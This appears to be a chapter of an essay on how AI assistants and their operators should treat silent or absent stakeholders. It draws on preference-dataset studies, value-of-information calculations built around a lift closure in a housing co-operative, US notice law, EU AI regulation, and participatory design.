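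PRISM is one of the more careful attempts to widen participation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values and backgrounds, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

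Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM's samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and elsewhere they set quotas so that the most active countries would not dominate. They report that PRISM as a whole is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all participants spoke English. Matching the census also doesn't correct for any differences between people who sign up for paid research and people of the same age, gender and ethnicity who don't.

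*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a much larger dataset than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The data are in several languages, which removes one of PRISM's barriers. But a balanced sample represents the people who are missing only if participants hold the same views as others in the same categories, an assumption that failed for Household Pulse.

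Zhang and colleagues also found that people can answer every question without revealing what they want. Before building the dataset, they surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries. Each participant saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Almost all of the replies favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security.

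The replies that developers ask people to compare usually come from models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained at least one that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, someone who wanted such a reply could not have chosen one. Asking the model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. Similarly, an assistant that asked residents to choose between a six-week closure and a seven-week one would not find out that some of them wanted the engineers to work at night.

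The 41 per cent figure depends on how the researchers classified values, which they did using another language model. That model agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The study covers only two broad dimensions of value, so it can't show how well the models match people's preferences on anything else.

Outsiders can at least examine these two datasets. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) note in *Which Humans?* that training data is often proprietary, which makes it hard to check whom it overrepresents or leaves out. For many commercial models, then, nobody outside the company can begin an analysis like Bradley and colleagues'.

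### "No preference" and "can't tell"

People who take part may still decline to choose, and researchers have to decide how to treat those responses. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of short routes taken by a delivery van in a simple simulated town. Participants could prefer either route, call them the "same", or answer "can't tell".

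The researchers fitted a model that gives each route a score and uses the scores to predict which one people will prefer. If $P$ is the predicted probability that someone prefers the first route, training tries to minimise

$$-\big[\mu_1\log P+\mu_2\log(1-P)\big]$$

summed over all the recorded comparisons. When someone chose the first route, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. When someone answered "same", both are 0.5, and the expression is smallest at $P=0.5$. Training therefore treats "same" as evidence that the two routes deserve equal scores.

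Treating the answer "same" as an equal preference for two options is sensible if the person has compared them and finds them equally good. It is misleading if the person is bored or pressed "same" to get to the next question. The answer also doesn't show whether both options are good or both are bad. A resident who thinks both plans for the lift are terrible could honestly answer "same", and a model trained on that answer alone would have no information about the objection.

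Knox and colleagues excluded the "can't tell" responses, though they note that one might try to extract information from them. Leaving them out does no harm if the comparisons people can't judge involve the same considerations as the ones they can. It could do harm if people can't judge a choice because it involves something they care about but don't understand. If residents couldn't judge how loud the drilling would be, an assistant that discarded their answers might infer that noise hardly mattered to them.

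The researchers also removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred running into a sheep to avoiding it. They took that preference as a sign of confusion or inattention, which is reasonable in a game whose aim they had set. The same inference would be harder to justify in a survey about values, where an unusual answer may be sincere. The final dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

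Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat indecision as information about how far apart two options are. In their model, people choose "About Equal" when they cannot easily perceive a difference. If two options have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that a person notices, the probability of choosing the first is

$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\delta+R_2-R_1}}$$

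The formula for the second option, $P_2$, is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With $\delta=1$, someone who values the options equally answers "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time. If they value one option three units more, that falls to 10 per cent. So this answer is fairly good evidence that the options are close, but it doesn't show that they are identical.

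In simulations, offering an "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. But the simulated people were programs that followed the model, and the researchers did not offer this option when they tested their approach on real people. The formula would fail for someone who sees a large difference but can't weigh it, such as a resident torn between one neighbour's need for sleep and another's need for the lift.

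Bıyık and colleagues also show that people may fail to give a useful answer because of the question itself. A robot learning how fast to move might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question divides the possible speeds in half, but few people could tell the two apart. An assistant that asked residents to choose between 41 and 42 days without a lift would likewise get many empty answers, and would be wrong to conclude that residents didn't care how long the closure lasted.

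PRISM's participants could mark some questions as not applicable and could decline to give personal details. They rated replies on a sliding scale, and if two replies tied for the highest score, the software randomly chose one of the two models to continue the conversation. All later ratings in that conversation concerned a model that the participant had rated no higher than the other.

These methods train only on recorded comparisons, so none of them covers people who never took part. Using the resulting model to serve those people assumes that they want what the participants want. Simulating their answers would still require an assumption about how they differ from the people whose answers the simulation learned from.

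### Inferring wishes from the state of the world

A machine may also be able to learn about people who have never answered a question by looking at what they have already done to their surroundings. Rohin Shah and colleagues introduced this idea in the 2019 paper *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In one of their examples, a robot enters a room where a vase stands in the most direct path across the floor. The vase is unbroken even though someone has been using the room, so that person has probably been carefully walking around it. The robot can infer that it should also walk around the vase, without anyone telling it.

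The method uses Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for what people want and $s$ for the state in which the machine finds the world, then

$$P(\theta\mid s)\propto P(s\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

To find $P(s\mid\theta)$, the machine considers what people might have done before it arrived and estimates how likely people with wishes $\theta$ would have been to leave the world in state $s$.

Suppose the lift assistant learns that someone has put a chair on every landing. It had previously estimated a 20 per cent chance that a resident had trouble with the stairs. It estimates that chairs would appear in 30 per cent of buildings with such a resident and in 2 per cent of those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 79 per cent. The assistant would have good reason for concern about the closure even if nobody had mentioned the stairs.

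If there were no chairs, the probability would fall only to 15 per cent, because most buildings have none whether or not anyone needs them. An arrangement that took effort is much stronger evidence that people want something than the lack of one is evidence that they don't care.

Inferring what people want from the way things are assumes that they could have arranged things differently. An intact vase is no evidence of anyone's wishes if it is bolted down. The absence of a ramp at the front door doesn't show that nobody wants one if the board has refused to pay for it or the subtenant has no right to alter the building.

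It also assumes that the machine knows who made the arrangement and when. The chairs may have belonged to a resident who died last year, or a neighbour may have put them out to get rid of them. Because several people share the building, its present state may reflect a compromise or the wishes of whoever has most control over it. Shah and colleagues' method reconstructs the past behaviour of a person acting on a single set of preferences, and they tested it in small simulated worlds where the machine knew how actions changed things. In a building with 20 households, people act on different preferences, and the machine lacks that knowledge.

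People with little money, authority or physical strength do less to shape the places where they live, so they leave fewer signs of what they want. Many of them are also less likely to answer a survey. An assistant that inferred the missing answers from the state of the building could therefore repeat the bias in the replies, and the agreement between the two sources would make the mistaken conclusion look better supported than it is.

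## When must a system ask, and how hard must it try?

An assistant that can't tell what a silent resident wants can ask again. But every question takes up somebody's time, and a resident who has already had three messages about the lift may not read a fourth. The assistant needs a way to decide when another question is worth asking.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists compare the cost of asking with the value of information, which is the improvement that the assistant can expect in its decision if it asks first. Let $L(a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$, and let $z$ be the result of asking, which may be a reply or silence. The value of asking is then

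$$V=\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]-\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid z]\Big]$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best choice the assistant can make now. The second is the expected loss from the best choice it can make after hearing the result. The assistant should ask if $V$ is greater than the loss caused by asking. If no possible result would change its choice, $V$ is zero.

Suppose one resident has said nothing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they depend on the lift. Closing the lift does harm of 100 to someone who depends on it and none to anyone else. A temporary stair lift costs 15 and prevents the harm. Asking costs 1. Residents who depend on the lift answer 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because many of them are ill, and other residents answer 50 per cent of the time.

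If the assistant doesn't ask, it should close the lift without installing the stair lift, because the expected harm is only 10. If it does ask, there are three possible results.

| Result of asking | Probability | Best response | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident who depends on the lift answers | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Install the stair lift | 0.15 |
| A resident who doesn't depend on it answers | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Close the lift | 0 |
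| Nobody answers | 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54 | Install the stair lift | 8.10 |

Including the cost of asking, the total is 9.25, which is better than 10. The stair lift is the best response to silence because silence here is evidence that a resident depends on the lift. The probability of hearing nothing is 0.54, of which 0.09 comes from residents who depend on the lift, so the chance that a silent resident depends on it rises from one in ten to one in six. Closing the lift would then do expected harm of 16.7, more than the stair lift costs.

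An assistant that reads silence as "no need" does worse than if it hadn't asked. It closes the lift whenever a resident doesn't reply, which brings an expected harm of 0.09 × 100 = 9 and a total of 10.15. An assistant that treats silence as no evidence either way does equally badly, because it still puts the chance of dependence at 10 per cent and closes the lift. The replies alone reduce the expected loss by 0.85, which is less than asking adds to it. The remaining gain of 0.90 comes from responding sensibly when nobody replies.

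In practice the assistant is unlikely to know how often people who depend on the lift answer their messages, but it can keep the expected loss to 9.25 without knowing. If it installs the stair lift unless the resident replies that they can manage, it saves the 15 only when someone who doesn't need the lift answers, which happens 45 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.55 × 15 = 9.25, however often the others reply. If residents who depend on the lift answered half the time, like everyone else, treating silence as "no need" would lower the expected loss to 6.75. But the assistant would have to be fairly confident of that reply rate before using this rule.

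The same method shows how hard to try. Suppose a neighbour could visit the flat at a cost of 4 and be sure of getting a true answer. Visiting straight away would bring the total to 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.5. Sending the message first, and visiting only if there is no reply, would bring it to

$$1+0.15+0.54\times\left(4+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 15\right)=4.66$$

So the best plan is to send a cheap message first, then make a more expensive visit to a resident who doesn't answer. Once the message has failed, a visit would be worth any cost up to 12.5. This assumes that the resident tells the visitor the truth, which the resident who fears the chair might not do if the visitor sat on the board.

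A worthwhile question can still fail if the person asked doesn't know what prompted it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Grabbing the top item at speed would probably bring down the stack, with an expected loss of 840. The robot isn't sure how much its operator cares about safety compared with speed, but it can ask her before going ahead, at a loss of 100. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent, and the robot's estimate is 50 per cent.

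The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something is wrong, so she expects to gain 49 from letting the robot proceed. She would say yes if it asked, so the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack probably falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would take the question as a warning and stop the robot.

Tong's result is theoretical and concerns a single supervisor, but the lesson also applies to the building. If the assistant knows someone can't manage the stairs, it should tell the board when it asks whether to book the closure. Otherwise, a board that has approved a dozen routine bookings will approve this one too.

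### When the answer would change nothing

Suppose an inspector has condemned the lift, and it must close whatever the residents think. On the calculation above, asking them about the closure has no value. Yet many people would feel that the residents had a right to hear about it and reply. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that competent adults should represent themselves, for the sake of respect and autonomy. Their argument doesn't depend on whether those adults get their way.

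One could try to include this in the calculation by counting being ignored as a loss. If ignoring a resident counts as a loss of 2 and asking them as a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile even when the answer can't change the decision. But then a board that found consultation annoying enough could justify skipping it, because its annoyance would count as a loss too. People who believe in a right to be heard usually mean a right that is harder to outweigh.

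A hearing that can't change anything may also be worse than none. If the board has already signed the contract, asking residents whether to close the lift wastes their time and misleads them about their influence. The assistant should tell them the closure is settled and explain why, then ask about whatever is still open, such as which weeks would be hardest or who will need shopping carried up.

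The assistant also shouldn't rely on the calculation alone, because it can only compute the value of an answer from the possibilities it has already considered. A resident might know that a ground-floor flat will be empty in March and that its owner would lend it to someone who can't use the stairs. An assistant that hadn't thought of this would undervalue the question, and one that was overconfident in general would see little value in asking anyone.

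### Notice and the right to be heard

Courts have long considered how hard one must try to reach people before deciding something in their absence. The best-known American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled the money of 113 small trusts, nearly three million dollars in all, and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period the accounts covered. To notify them of the case, the bank did only what New York law required, which was to publish a notice in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The notice named the trusts but not the beneficiaries.

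The Court held that this wasn't enough for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank knew. The right to be heard is worth little to someone who doesn't know about the case and so can't choose whether to contest it. Notice must therefore be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties". The Court added that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process", and that the sender should use a method someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might choose.

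How much effort this takes depends on the person:

- **People with known addresses.** The bank had to write to them, at least by ordinary post. It had already done so when it set up the fund, so another letter was hardly a serious burden.
- **People whose identity or whereabouts the bank couldn't find with due diligence.** The newspaper notice was enough, because no practical alternative was much more likely to reach them.
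- **People with remote or uncertain interests.** The bank didn't have to investigate who they were, since constant searches could have used up the savings that made the fund worthwhile.

The Court did not require the bank to hand papers to each beneficiary in person. The beneficiaries all had the same interest in honest management of the fund, so if most of them got the letter, somebody would probably object, and a successful objection would benefit everyone. One justice, Harold Burton, dissented, arguing that the state should decide how much notice to require.

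The co-operative could borrow most of the U.S. Supreme Court's test, although the Court was interpreting a constitutional limit on what states may do to people's life, liberty or property through legal proceedings. The email to the mailing list would pass part of the test. The test is whether the method was reasonable, not whether every message arrived, so one lost email needn't invalidate a decision. But if the assistant learns that a message bounced, it should try another way, as someone who really wanted to inform the household would.

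The argument about shared interests doesn't apply here. A ground-floor resident who reads the email has no particular reason to object on behalf of a wheelchair user on the fifth floor. Reaching most of the building therefore protects the rest much less than reaching most of the beneficiaries did in *Mullane*, so the assistant has to pay attention to which households it has missed.

The subtenant falls between the Court's categories. The assistant doesn't have the subtenant's name, and the Court didn't require the bank to search for everyone it could have found. But the Court excused the bank because many of the interests were so remote, whereas the subtenant will climb the stairs every day, and a poster in the entrance hall would cost almost nothing.

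*Mullane* also shows why relying on an intermediary is risky. A trustee would normally warn beneficiaries of a threat to their interests, but in that case the trustee was asking to be released from their claims. The member who sublet the flat is in a similar position if the subtenant's complaint might lead to a demand for lower rent, so an assistant can't count on that member to pass on the message.

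The U.S. Supreme Court has since applied the same principle to people with more at stake than a share in a pooled fund. In 1956 it held that a newspaper notice wasn't enough before proceedings to set compensation for land taken for public use, since nothing prevented direct notice. In 1982 it held that Kentucky had violated tenants' rights by ordering their eviction without adequately notifying them.

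### Free, prior and informed consent

Under *Mullane*, a court can go ahead once it has given proper notice, even if nobody replies. Some decisions require consent as well. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, says no relocation of indigenous peoples may take place without their free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has coerced them, prior if they are asked before the decision, and informed if they know what they would be agreeing to.

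Under the Declaration, states must also consult these peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their consent to other measures that may affect them, such as new laws or projects on their land. Governments and scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. Either way, a state that sends a letter and gets no reply has not obtained consent.

The right belongs to peoples with a history of losing their land to decisions made elsewhere, and it would be odd to extend it to every resident of a building. Twenty households with a veto each might never replace the lift. But some smaller decisions do need the consent of the person concerned. If the engineers have to run a cable through someone's flat, the assistant needs the occupant to agree first, and can't just announce that drilling will go ahead on Friday unless they object.

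"Prior" is the condition an assistant could most easily break without noticing. By the time it writes to the residents, it may have compared six contractors, reserved a date and paid a deposit, and each step makes it harder to act on their answers.

### Consultation under European Union law

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty that resembles a duty to consult. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, certain organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and some organisations in banking and insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm it might do to them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how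 people can complain.

The organisation has to identify the affected groups, but the article doesn't require it to ask them anything. The closest the law comes is in the preamble, where, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital helps to explain a law but doesn't create a duty, and "could" is weak wording even for a recital, so an organisation could complete the whole assessment without consulting any of them.

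The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment lets organisations copy or refer to relevant parts of an earlier data protection assessment, and it added no duty to consult. It also delayed the rules for this kind of high-risk system, which now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

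Data protection law goes a little further. Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, requires an organisation carrying out a data protection assessment to "seek the views" of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". This is a duty to ask, with a wide exception. It covers only people whose personal data the organisation processes, so the member whose address is on the mailing list would have a claim under it, but the subtenant, about whom the assistant knows nothing, would not.

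The lift assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 27 wouldn't apply to it. Even where the article does apply, it doesn't ensure that anyone hears from the quiet people organisations must list.

### Stopping when information is missing

Financial regulators have a stricter rule for some missing answers. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) contrasts EU and Swiss law. Both require advisers to seek certain facts from clients, such as their financial situation and objectives when the advice concerns a whole portfolio. If a client doesn't supply the necessary information, the EU rule bars the adviser from making a recommendation. The Swiss rule requires the adviser to warn the client that it can't assess whether the investment is suitable, but doesn't expressly bar the adviser from continuing.

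The EU rule makes the adviser responsible for dealing with a client's silence, and the adviser can't fill a gap with what a typical client would want. Kurz and colleagues show in a simulation why this might matter for AI. They gave an optimising system a description of a client that omitted some liabilities. Across eight decisions, the omission led to two plans that didn't keep enough money available, although the system had correctly optimised for the client described to it. The researchers constructed the cases, so the result illustrates how such an error can happen but not how often it would.

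A similar rule for the lift would forbid the assistant to recommend a closure until it knew whether anyone in the building couldn't manage the stairs. The rule is appealing when one missing fact could make a plan dangerous. But it works well in finance partly because a client who gets no recommendation can usually keep their existing investments for a while. The lift would keep wearing out while the assistant waited, and one household that never answered could delay a recommendation indefinitely for everyone. The Swiss approach of saying plainly what the adviser doesn't know would avoid this deadlock but do less for a resident who needed the lift.

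### A graded duty to ask

These rules differ mostly because the situations differ, so a single duty that grows with the circumstances can capture much of what is sensible in them. The calculation for the stair lift suggests how it should grow. The assistant should make another attempt to get someone's view if

$$q\times r\times d\times(1-u)\times S>c$$

Here $S$ is the harm that the right answer could prevent, and $u$ is the share of that harm that someone could repair later. $q$ is the chance that the person's silence is involuntary, $r$ is the chance that another attempt would get an answer if it is, and $d$ is the chance that the answer would change the plan. The burden of asking, $c$, includes the time of the person asked and any delay. The formula assumes that asking again gains nothing from people who have freely chosen to stay out.

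For the resident in hospital, $S$ might be 100, and nothing could be put right later. If $q$ is 0.9, $r$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.2, another attempt is worth 9, which easily justifies a phone call to the ward. For the resident who wrote that the others should decide, $q$ might be 0.02. If the other numbers stay the same, another attempt is worth only 0.2, and the assistant should leave that resident alone. The numbers are guesses, but 9 and 0.2 are so far apart that even rather bad guesses would lead to the same advice.

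The assistant can often improve its guess about $q$. A bounced message suggests that the silence is involuntary, as does silence from someone who normally replies within a day. Silence from a resident who has ignored every message for years gives less reason for alarm. If the board has punished objectors before, $q$ is higher for everyone.

When a person is hard to reach, $r$ is close to zero and so is the left side of the formula. This gives the assistant little reason to try again, although the person may suffer just as much as someone who is easy to reach. The assistant should still look after that person's interests, by putting the effort into protecting them, for instance by installing the stair lift, or into finding someone who can properly speak for them.

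The right to be heard also sets a minimum that doesn't depend on the formula. Everyone with more than a trivial stake should get at least one notice, in a form likely to reach them, even if the assistant is sure it knows what they would say. The table shows what this duty might require for different decisions.

| Decision | What the assistant should do first | If a resident stays silent |
|---|---|---|
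| Move an inspection of the lift by a day | Send one email to everyone | Go ahead |
| Close the lift for six weeks | Send notice to every flat by email and on paper, then follow up once by a different route | Record no view and let the vote decide |
| Close the lift when a silent resident may be unable to use the stairs | Have someone independent of the board call or visit | Install a stair lift, or postpone the work |
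| Run a cable through a resident's flat | Get the resident's agreement | Don't do it |

The co-operative has to take on part of this duty, because an assistant with only an email account can't visit anyone. The assistant should tell the co-operative which households it hasn't heard from and what someone still needs to do. It can also refuse to report the consultation as complete until someone has done it.

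### Overload, privacy and delay

One objection to asking is that people already get too many messages. If 20 households each spend three minutes reading and answering a question, it takes an hour of their time. An assistant that considers only its own effort will ask far too often.

Asking too many questions also makes later ones less useful. In the stair lift example, half of the residents who didn't need the lift replied. If message fatigue cut that to 30 per cent, the assistant's lowest possible expected loss after asking would be 10.15, and it would again do better not to ask. Asking is worthwhile only if at least 44 per cent of these residents reply. A trivial question can therefore make a later, important one less useful, and the people who sent the trivial one may never notice.

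This is a good reason to ask less about small things, which the graded duty already allows. The assistant can also combine several questions into one message and let residents choose which subjects it contacts them about. The burden is harder to reduce for people with the most at stake. A resident who uses a wheelchair has a strong claim to be asked about almost every job in the building, and may get very tired of explaining the same needs. With the resident's permission, the assistant could record those needs once and check occasionally that they haven't changed.

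A record like that raises a privacy objection, because the assistant would hold information about people's health that a breach or a curious board member could expose. Even looking for people can harm them. The subtenant may be living there without the board's permission, and a letter addressed by name would reveal their presence. Kurz and colleagues note in their legal analysis of financial advice that whether a decision requires some information is a separate question from whether the law allows anyone to collect it.

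The assistant can often do without sensitive information. It can ask, "Would you need help if the lift were closed?" instead of asking for a diagnosis. It can address notices to everyone who lives in the building, which reaches the subtenant without naming them. Installing the stair lift unless the resident says it isn't needed is also fairly private, because people who need it don't have to say anything. But the neighbours will see a stair lift outside one flat and draw conclusions. The resident should decide whether to accept a worse arrangement to keep an illness secret.

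Asking also takes time, and somebody may be harmed while the assistant waits. In the earlier example, sending a message and then visiting a silent resident cut the expected loss from 10 to 4.66, so the delay is justified only if it adds no more than 5.34 to the expected loss. A deadline limits the delay and stops anyone from blocking the work by refusing to answer. In *Mullane*, the Court likewise would not let notice requirements make it impossible to settle a trust's accounts.

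A shortage of time is often the fault of whoever started late. If the board knew in October that the lift would need replacing in March, it can't fairly say in February that there is no time to contact the hospital. In a real emergency, such as when an engineer finds a damaged cable at night, the assistant should take the lift out of service at once without asking, tell everyone, and arrange help for anyone stranded. It can wait until the next morning to ask about the repairs, but the emergency doesn't justify signing a contract for a six-week closure before asking.

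## What has participatory design learned about who is missing?

Participatory design, in which designers develop a system together with the people it will affect, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s. Factories and offices were automating, and workers feared that automation would replace them or make their skills worthless. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues recount in *Participatory AI* (2025) that trade unions worked with researchers to influence how employers used the new machines.

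Designers and workers were supposed to learn from each other. Designers studied how people did their jobs, and workers learned what the technology could do. The designers also tried to strengthen whole groups of workers, since a single worker has little power over an employer.

In those early projects, the employer knew who worked in the factory, and a union could speak for members who missed the meeting. The developer of an AI system for the general public has no such list of the people it affects, and most of them don't belong to any organisation that negotiates with the developer. Elmqvist and colleagues report a conflict between letting people identify themselves as part of the affected public and treating the public as a population that a company can count. The lift assistant counts addresses on a mailing list, so it misses the subtenant, who would certainly claim to be affected.

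Another difference is that training the largest models can cost more than a billion dollars, a barrier that Elmqvist and colleagues accept no community process can realistically overcome. They mostly apply participatory design to the smaller systems that developers build on top of those models. But participation can sometimes reach further. In one project they cite, people without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

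### Work, consultation and justice

"Participation" can mean very different things. Makovska, Fletcher and Stoyanovich (2025), in *ONION*, summarise a widely used classification by Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish three forms:

- **Participation as work.** People contribute labour to the design.
- **Participation as consultation.** People give their views but have no power over the decision.
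- **Participation as justice.** People take part in a way that promotes fairness and corrects imbalances of power.

Residents who test the assistant's buttons are doing work, and those who answer its email about the closure are being consulted if the board can ignore their answers. It would be closer to justice to let the households that depend on the lift block a plan that would leave them stranded.

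Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for participation that satisfies a legal requirement or improves an organisation's image without giving people meaningful involvement. They also warn about hidden participation, in which people don't know they are taking part. If the assistant learned residents' habits from the log of lift journeys, the board could claim that everyone who had used the lift helped to design the plan, even though none of them would have had a chance to object or ask for payment.

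The number of participants in a project means little without an account of what they could change. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review that judged recent participatory AI projects by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens gain. The review found that most of the projects informed or consulted people without sharing control with them.

### Who was missing from recent studies?

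*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* looked at people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. The team interviewed 12 people, three from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They advertised in researchers' Slack groups, activists' mailing lists and forums for online moderators, and gave each person a $25 gift card for an interview of about an hour.

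Most of the data workers had little information about how companies used their work and little chance to refuse. Sabrina (a pseudonym) was a volunteer moderator on a website whose text trains language models. She could either leave a community she cared about or let companies use her work, and she said that nobody should take her staying as consent. Her silence fails Simmons's conditions because objecting would have meant giving up that community.

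The researchers note that nobody in their sample identified as genderqueer or gender non-conforming. Their recruitment probably also left out a much larger group, people who don't know that their work trains AI. Participants had to have taken part in AI as a researcher, developer, activist or data contributor in the previous two years, and people who didn't know they had done so would be unlikely to answer the advertisement. Sabrina said that many of her fellow moderators hadn't thought about it, and "Fiona", a paid moderator, had not realised at the time that she was training an AI system. The researchers don't report trying to find out why other people didn't respond.

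Some hospitals now record attempts to resuscitate children, so that AI systems can document the treatment, assess the team and learn from the footage. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers, researchers and institutions have mostly designed these systems without involving the clinicians, parents and children they record. The paper is a position paper and reports no interviews or survey of its own, but it cites a review that screened 819 articles on AI in healthcare and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with a well-known method for building people's values into a design.

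Parents can't calmly consider a consent form while doctors are trying to save their child, and a young patient may be unable to answer at all, so nobody asks them during the emergency. But designers could have spoken months earlier to parents who had been through one. De Masi and colleagues cite studies in which parents and staff were willing to help, and blame the lack of consultation on institutions that don't make it a priority. They may be right, but they don't present evidence from the institutions themselves.

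They also cite surveys in which about half of physicians opposed recording, often for fear of being sued. People also act differently when they know someone is watching. In one study they mention, clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour under observation and 1.48 times otherwise. A developer who learns from recordings instead of asking people may therefore learn how they behave on camera rather than how they usually behave.

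De Masi and colleagues suggest that the hospital could record during the emergency on its own authority, then contact the family within 48 hours about consent. The family could allow or refuse each use of the footage separately, and if they never answered, the strictest settings would stay in place. This suits people who have just been through something terrible much better than "I will proceed on Friday unless you object", which treats silence as consent.

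Elmqvist and colleagues describe five projects in more detail. The table shows who took part in each and what limited their involvement.

| Project | Who took part | Who was missing or had little influence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in language lessons | Teachers and students, with a long partnership at one high school | Most other schools | Teachers' lack of time, and limited school resources |
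| AI in creative work | 30 professionals in graphic design and music | Freelancers, small studios and marginalised groups, who are often underrepresented | Lack of time for long projects |
| A tool that suggests links to Wikipedia editors | Five editors who had already been involved in AI development there | Editors without that experience, and readers | None given |
| Local weather forecasts for farmers | Farmers at workshops, and one on the company's advisory board | Smaller farms gained less, and farmers didn't own the data | Larger farms could spend more on data, and the company was in a hurry to sell its product |
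| Quality checks at the LEGO Group | Workers who measure the bricks | Workers had no part in choosing the AI methods | Staff shortages and lack of time |

Participants did change some of these systems. The LEGO workers rejected augmented-reality glasses, and the designers eventually built a display into the measuring table. Farmers were used to sharp weather maps and might have mistaken a blurred map of probabilities for a worse forecast, so the company redrew the map. But in both cases, the participants mainly influenced what the system looked like.

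Elmqvist and colleagues chose projects that at least one of them already knew, to illustrate their approach rather than test it. Lack of time is a plausible explanation for who was missing, but it comes from people who organised or took part in the projects. None of the accounts describes anyone asking the people who stayed away why they did. A project could do this fairly cheaply by listing everyone it invited, recording whether the invitation arrived, and phoning a few of those who didn't reply. If several said the workshop clashed with school pick-up, the organisers could move it.

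### Public input at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The organisers wanted a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions.

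The results formed a "constitution", a set of written principles for training a model. Anthropic reports in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the public agreed with some of the company's rules but had different preferences in other areas. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's version. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks.

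This experiment showed that public input can change how a model behaves, but it didn't show that people who took no part would agree with the rules. It excluded children and everyone outside the United States, though people in many countries use chatbots. As with PRISM, the people who chose to take part may have differed from those who didn't.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that compared the rules in the Model Spec with the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

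1. OpenAI selected requests to a chatbot for which the best answer might be a matter of opinion. It produced four possible replies to each, three of them meant to cover a range of realistic views.
2. Each participant ranked the replies to between five and 20 requests and explained their choices.
3. A language model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and the researchers compared the two rankings.
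4. Where they differed, the researchers and another model each looked for changes to the rules that would fit the participants' views better.
5. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt.

On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules with higher levels of authority.

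The 80 per cent figure may partly reflect the model's earlier training rather than how well the rules match what people want. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences before it applied the rules, which probably affected how it interpreted them.

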